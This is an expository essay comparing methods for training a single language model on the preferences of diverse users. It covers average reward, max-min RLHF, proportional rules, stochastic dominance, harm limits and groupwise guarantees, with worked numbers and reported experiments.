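A trained model can serve a minority badly for two reasons. Training on pooled data may give too little weight to strong preferences and so fail to maximise the average reward, or the average itself may favour the majority. Better estimates of the average would fix the first problem but not the second.

Suppose a response is worth 1 more than the alternative to most users and 8 less to everybody else.

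| Majority's share of users | Average difference | Share of pooled comparisons the response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | −2.15 | 48% |
| 80% | −0.8 | 58% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 66% |

The response has the higher average reward only if the majority makes up more than 8/9 of users (88.9%), but it wins most pooled comparisons whenever the majority exceeds 68.4%. Between these two shares, the minority's complaint is about pooled training, because a developer who maximised average reward would choose the alternative. Above 88.9%, both methods select the same response, so anyone who objects has to object to averaging.

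### When the average protects a minority

In the Pell Grant example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, pooled training is at fault. When a college-admissions chatbot mentions the grant, utility falls by 1 for 80% of students and rises by 6 for the poorer 20%, so average utility rises but the response loses most comparisons.

Maximising the average would therefore protect the poorer students without any special rule for minorities. Each of them counts six times as much as a student who finds the information a nuisance, so their preference wins as long as they make up more than one seventh of the population.

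Averaging can protect a minority only if the minority is in the population that the developer averages over. In the example, the company's customers are richer than students in general. If poorer students were 20% of applicants but only 10% of customers, the average over customers would be 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and the chatbot should leave the grant out. The protection also disappears if the developer gives everybody's preferences the same strength on each prompt, because the 80% majority then decides the outcome.

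### When the average approves the harm

In the 90% case, better data and better estimates would not help the minority. The table compares four rules. It counts the alternative as worth 0 to everyone and ignores the KL penalty. The developer chooses only how often the model gives the response.

| Rule | How often the model gives the response | Majority's expected reward | Minority's expected reward | Average |
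|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 100% | 1 | −8 | 0.1 |
| Shares in proportion to group size | 90% | 0.9 | −7.2 | 0.09 |
| Harm limit (nobody may lose more than 2) | 25% | 0.25 | −2 | 0.025 |
| Max-min | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Max-min protects the minority here by rejecting the response, which lowers average reward by only 0.1. But it would also reject the response if the minority were one user in 1,000, lowering the average by 0.99, or if the minority lost 0.01 instead of 8, lowering it by 0.90. The harm limit also ignores the minority's size, but it would allow a loss of 0.01.

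This harm limit applies to expected reward, so a member of the minority who gets the response still loses 8. The limit only makes that happen less often. That may be acceptable if the harm is an irritating tone, but a developer would want to rule out a response that recommends a dangerous dosage altogether.

### Max-min training

The best-known alternative to averaging comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They begin with what they call an impossibility result about pooled training. For each user type, they compare the policy from pooled training with the type's personal policy, scoring both on the type's own penalised objective. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the gap for type u is at least

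constant · ε_u · (1 − w_u) / λ².

The number ε_u measures how unusual the type's choices are. With two types, it is the distance between their choice probabilities. The factor 1 − w_u appears because the pooled preference probability is closer to the larger type's choice probability. Suppose 80% of users pick a response 90% of the time and the other 20% pick it 10% of the time. The pooled probability is 0.74, which is 0.16 from the majority's probability and 0.64 from the minority's.

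The theorem is a weaker argument against pooled training than its name suggests. Its benchmark is each user's personal policy, and no single policy can match two different personal policies. The average policy and the max-min policy would also fall short of this benchmark, so the result is an argument for personalisation.

For developers who still want one model, Chakraborty and colleagues propose this objective:

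maximise [the lowest expected reward of any type] − λ · KL(π, π_ref).

One alternative to averaging is to sort users into clusters according to their choices and fit a reward model to each cluster. Training then repeatedly finds the cluster with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that cluster's reward. Comparing rewards between clusters requires a common zero point, which choices alone do not supply.

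Max-min is closely related to averaging. The lowest of several expected rewards equals the lowest weighted average that any weights could produce. The penalised objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so by a standard minimax theorem, the max-min policy is the average policy for the least favourable weights. In effect, max-min weights the types by how badly off they are instead of by how many people belong to them, and in the 90% case it gives all the weight to the minority.

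Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method by training GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the preference data, 80% of users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long-winded reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about sentiment, so a short, positive review suited everybody and also had the highest average reward. The experiment did not include a policy trained on the average of the two reward models, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from protecting the worst-off type of user or from learning the two rewards separately.

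In a larger test on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, GPT-4 simulated annotators from pairs of groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of its choices and 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. The clustering step sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds.

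The next table shows the share of comparisons each trained policy won against the original Tulu2-7B model, with GPT-4 judging by each group's preferences. The first figure is for the group that was larger in the ten-to-one data.

| Pair of groups | Max-min | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
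| 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Compared with pooled training on ten-to-one data, max-min improved the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points, with no visible loss for the larger group. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of users for learning the separate reward models, so pooled training on equal groups is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, max-min's gain for the smaller group is 2 to 8 points. The test used 50 prompts, so each figure has a sampling error of about 7 points. Win rates also do not measure how much max-min lowers average reward.

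### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group-robust optimisation applies the same worst-case idea to the training loss instead of the reward. A developer divides the comparisons by group and minimises the largest group loss. This avoids comparing reward levels between groups, so it needs no common zero point. But Brodkey and colleagues point out that limiting a group's training loss does not guarantee anything about its welfare.

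The two can differ greatly even for a single pair of responses. If the model predicts that each response wins half the time, every group has a loss of log 2 per comparison. Suppose one group leans towards y and another towards z. Any other prediction raises the loss of one of them above log 2, so the worst group's loss is smallest when the model predicts 50%. Under DPO, the trained policy would then keep the reference policy's odds between y and z. This happens whether the people who favour y pick it 51% or 99% of the time, and whether they are 10% or 99% of users. Across many pairs, a group can make up on one pair what it loses on another, so real training would not hold the policy as strictly to the reference odds.

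### Shares in proportion to group size

Some rules fall between averaging and max-min. Suppose 90% of users get a utility of 1 from response y and 0 from response z, and the other 10% get the reverse.

| Rule | How often the model gives y | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 0.90 |
| Nash product | 90% | 0.82 |
| Max-min | 50% | 0.50 |

The Nash product here raises each type's expected utility to the power of its user weight before multiplying. If the model gives y with probability p, the product is p^0.9 · (1 − p)^0.1, which is largest at p = 0.9. The model therefore gives each group its favourite in proportion to the group's size. No group can end up with zero utility, because that would make the whole product zero. Using the Nash product lowers average utility by 0.08, compared with 0.40 for max-min.

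Leximin refines max-min by breaking ties between policies that are equally good for the worst-off type. It compares them by the second-worst-off type, then the third, and so on. If the worst-off type gets 0 from every response, for example, all policies tie under max-min, but leximin still favors those that are better for the other types.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if slightly more than half of people prefer y to z, both Nash learning and RLHF without a KL penalty produce y every time. If support for y drops just below half, they switch entirely to z. The paper proposes a proportional alternative, in which each response's probability must be at least some guaranteed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. It also limits how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting its preferences, and the limit depends on the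 group's size.

Random dictatorship, in which the model gives the favourite response of a randomly drawn person, would exactly match the share of people who favour each response. But pooled comparisons aren't enough to determine which responses people rank first. If half of people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, each response wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, even though the favourites are A and C in the first population and B and C in the second.

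Kim and colleagues therefore work out what shares of people could have each response as their favourite, given the pooled data, and choose a policy close to those shares. For example, people whose favourite is response y always pick it, so if y wins 30% of its comparisons with some rival, at most 30% of people can have it as their favourite. An adjustable setting moves the policy from proportional shares towards a response that beats each of the others by majority, if there is one.

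This reasoning assumes that people never choose the response they like less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is 1 lower than its rival's for everyone still wins 27% of comparisons. The data would then be consistent with up to 27% of people preferring that response, even though nobody does.

Proportional shares also ignore second choices, as Kim and colleagues note. In the earlier example of feedback on a draft, the balanced reply had the highest average reward but was nobody's favourite, so exact proportionality would never produce it. Proportionality doesn't protect against harm either. In the 90% case, it gives the harmful response nine times out of ten. It suits disagreements in which people mainly want their own view represented some of the time.

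### Changes that every user would accept

Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, look for changes to a policy that make nobody worse off. They start from each user's ranking of a set of outputs. A new policy stochastically dominates the old one for a user if its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function that fits the user's ranking. This means the new policy must be at least as likely to produce the user's favourite output, at least as likely to produce one of their top two, and so on down the list. The condition uses only rankings, so users' rewards don't need a common unit or zero point.

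Training may move probability from one output to another if every user ranks the new output at least as high as the old one. In the feedback example, everybody would rank gibberish below the three proper replies, so training could remove it. But it could not make the balanced reply more common by making the blunt and encouraging ones rarer, because somebody would then be less likely to get their favourite. If the reference policy gives the three replies equally often, the average reward would stay at 2.33, although it could be 3. Each additional user with a different ranking rules out more changes.

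Farajzadeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that moves across a plane to a goal. Two rankers preferred short paths, and one of them also wanted the robot to avoid certain regions. The table shows how much each ranker's reward improved over the starting policy, in standard deviations of that policy's reward. The last column shows the improvement in an equal mixture of the two rewards, measured in the mixture's own standard deviations, so it is not the mean of the other two columns.

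| Training method | First ranker | Second ranker | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true rewards, combined | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
| Self-play, a method similar to Nash learning | 1.80 | −0.22 | 1.77 |
| Stochastic dominance | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.09 |

Only stochastic dominance improved the outcome for both rankers, and its gain on the equal mixture was 38% smaller than self-play's. It is hard to say how much of this difference was due to the guarantee. The policy trained on the true rewards should have done well on the mixture but did worst, so the differences partly reflect how well each method happened to train. The experiment also had only two rankers and no language model.

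### Averaging with a limit on harm

Stochastic dominance forbids any loss, however large the gain to others. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead use a change of variables to maximise average welfare subject to limits that the developer sets. As before, they assume that the model chooses between two given options and that people's utilities are weighted sums of the options' features.

A model's impact is how much more of each feature it delivers, on average, than a coin toss would. For each choice, this is the first option's features minus the second's, multiplied by (p − ½), where p is the probability that the model picks the first option. The model's impact is the average of these products over all the choices it faces. A person's welfare is the sum of the impact on each feature times the weight that person puts on it.

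Suppose a model that allocates food donations has an impact of 2 on the poverty of the recipients and −1 on how close they are. A person who gives poverty a weight of 3 and closeness a weight of 1 has a welfare of 5 under the model, while a person who reverses those weights has a welfare of −1 and would prefer a coin toss.

Welfare is a complicated function of a model's parameters but a simple sum when written in terms of the model's impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and that every impact inside it corresponds to some setting of the parameters. A limit on harm cuts off part of this shape, leaving another flat side. Finding the highest average welfare within the limits is therefore a linear programme, which computers can solve exactly. The developer then finds parameters that produce the best impact.

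The solution maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare in which person n has the weight w_n + η_n. The extra weight η_n is zero for anybody whose welfare is above their limit. For people exactly at the limit, it measures how fast average welfare falls as the limit becomes stricter. In the 90% case, the limit of −2 raises the minority's total weight from 0.1 to 0.1125. The response and the alternative are then equally good, which is why the model mixes them. Tightening the limit from −2 to −1 lowers average welfare from 0.025 to 0.0125, a fall equal to the minority's extra weight of 0.0125.

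Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several limits. A developer could require that nobody does worse than under a coin toss, that nobody does worse than under random dictatorship, or that nobody loses more than a fixed fraction of the most they could gain. The strictest option sets everybody's limit at the highest welfare that can be guaranteed to the worst-off person. This is max-min, with average welfare used to choose among the remaining policies. A developer can also apply these limits to groups, using each group's average preferences.

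They also consider limits that depend on how much others gain. A person with public spirit γ, a number between 0 and 1, accepts a loss if (1 − γ) times the loss is no more than γ times the gain in average welfare. At γ = 0.5, people accept losses up to the size of that gain. In the 90% case, the minority would lose 8 while average welfare rose by 0.1, and they would accept this loss only if γ were at least 0.988.

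A limit on a person's welfare applies to their average welfare across all the model's choices, not to each choice separately. This allows compromise, because people can lose on questions they hardly care about in exchange for gains on questions that matter to them. But a model could also stay within the limit while badly harming someone on a single question.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried these limits on the four datasets described earlier. On the Community Alignment dataset of language-model responses, some annotators would be worse off than with a coin toss whether the developer maximised average welfare, used pooled training or used random dictatorship. The harm limits removed these losses, but average welfare fell as the limits became stricter. Most of this fall came from a few people at their limits, and removing any one of them would have benefited everybody else.

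In the kidney and food datasets, people's preferences differed mainly in strength, so there is less conflict to resolve with a harm limit. In the trolley problems, which ask whom a vehicle should spare, people's preferences also differed in direction.

A limit protects a person only if the developer has estimated that person's preferences well. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked how well each person's fitted preferences predicted choices left out of the fit.

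| Dataset | Comparisons per person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 88% |
| Food donation | 45 | 80% |
| Language-model responses | 57 | 75% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60% |

For the trolley problems, the predictions were so overconfident that predicting 50% every time would have given a lower log loss. A guarantee for each individual there would mostly protect noise in the predictions. The finding that a few people make the result much worse for others is also uncertain. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each annotator's language-model comparisons in half and used each half to estimate how much each person's participation affects every other person. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39.

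### A guarantee for every group

All the methods so far give everybody the same policy, which is why protecting a minority involves a tradeoff. In the 90% case, if the developer knew which users were in the minority, the model could give them the alternative and give the majority the original response. The average would be 0.9 instead of 0.1, and nobody would lose anything.

Brodkey and colleagues extend this idea to groups that overlap. A user might belong to several groups, such as women, parents and people over 50, and each group might prefer different answers. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies, most of which would have very little training data.

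Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback, keeps one policy and one weight for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the policies of the groups they belong to. After a person compares responses, the algorithm adjusts the policies and weights of that person's groups. Each group's policy moves towards the preferred response, and its weight rises if its policy would have done better than the mixture. The final model averages the mixtures from all rounds of training.

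With enough data, no fixed policy beats the final model by more than a small margin among the members of any listed group, so the straight-line argument behind Nash learning's distortion bound applies to each group separately. If b is the same for everyone, the best fixed policy for a group is at most K times as good for its members as the model is. This ratio approaches 1 when nearly all members of the group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows. Max-min provides no such guarantee for groups other than the worst-off one.

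The coffee figures given earlier come from a test of this method on 3,369 people's ratings. The six groups were the whole sample and five groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For the worst-served group, the table compares the policy its members got with the best fixed policy for that group, and shows how many times as good the fixed policy would have been on average.

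| Method | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one group for everybody | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training (all options equally likely) | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, both methods that ignored groups raised average welfare across the sample but left the worst-served group worse off than with no training. Groupwise learning beat the other three methods in every group. These comparisons followed the ratings without noise, and the theory has no guarantees for that case. With noisy choices at b = 4, the figures were 1.09 for groupwise learning and 1.27 for Nash learning.

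Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the synthetic ratings by playing 16 personas and rating six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Two of the answers were wrong, which helps explain why leaving the model untrained did so badly on these ratings.

The method worked on much less data than its proof requires. With four options, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5 and 3,000 users, the formula for a group with 20% of users gives a margin of about 2.1 at 95% confidence, which guarantees nothing because no margin can exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take nearly a million users. The algorithm also learns only about a fixed list of responses to one prompt, so a chatbot that writes new answers to new questions would need a version that generalises across prompts.

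### Groups and the people inside them

Each of these methods requires someone to decide which groups count, and that decision can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose the 10% who lose 8 are spread evenly across every age, gender and region. Each of these groups has an average reward of 0.1, so the response passes both max-min over the groups and a group harm limit. If they all lived in one region and made up half of its population, the region's average would be −3.5, and the response would fail max-min. The average reward across all users is 0.1 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how the developer groups them.

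Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups for the coffee study by judgment, after looking at a reserved part of the data, and kept them fixed during the tests. This is reasonable for an exploratory study, but in a deployed product, a group that nobody thought to list would have no guarantee. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting limits and weights concentrates power in whoever sets them, but note that the choice of labellers in pooled training already affects who is harmed.

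Developers can group users by clustering their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do. This finds people who want the same things even if they share no demographic trait. But the developer still chooses the number of clusters, and a small minority may end up in a larger group's cluster. Demographic groups are easier to explain and audit, but groupwise learning then requires users' traits as input when the model answers, and some users will not want to reveal them.

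A guarantee for a group covers only its members' average. If 90% of women gain 1 from a response and 10% lose 8, giving it to every woman satisfies a guarantee for women, because the average gain is 0.1. Adding smaller groups helps, and Brodkey and colleagues' bounds depend only logarithmically on the number of groups. But a group of 50 people supplies only 50 comparisons, which are too few to establish what its members want.

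Limits for individuals avoid the problem of drawing boundaries, but they let a single person hold back a change that benefits everybody else. That is right if the person would suffer serious harm, but not if they exaggerated, answered carelessly or dislike what other people enjoy.
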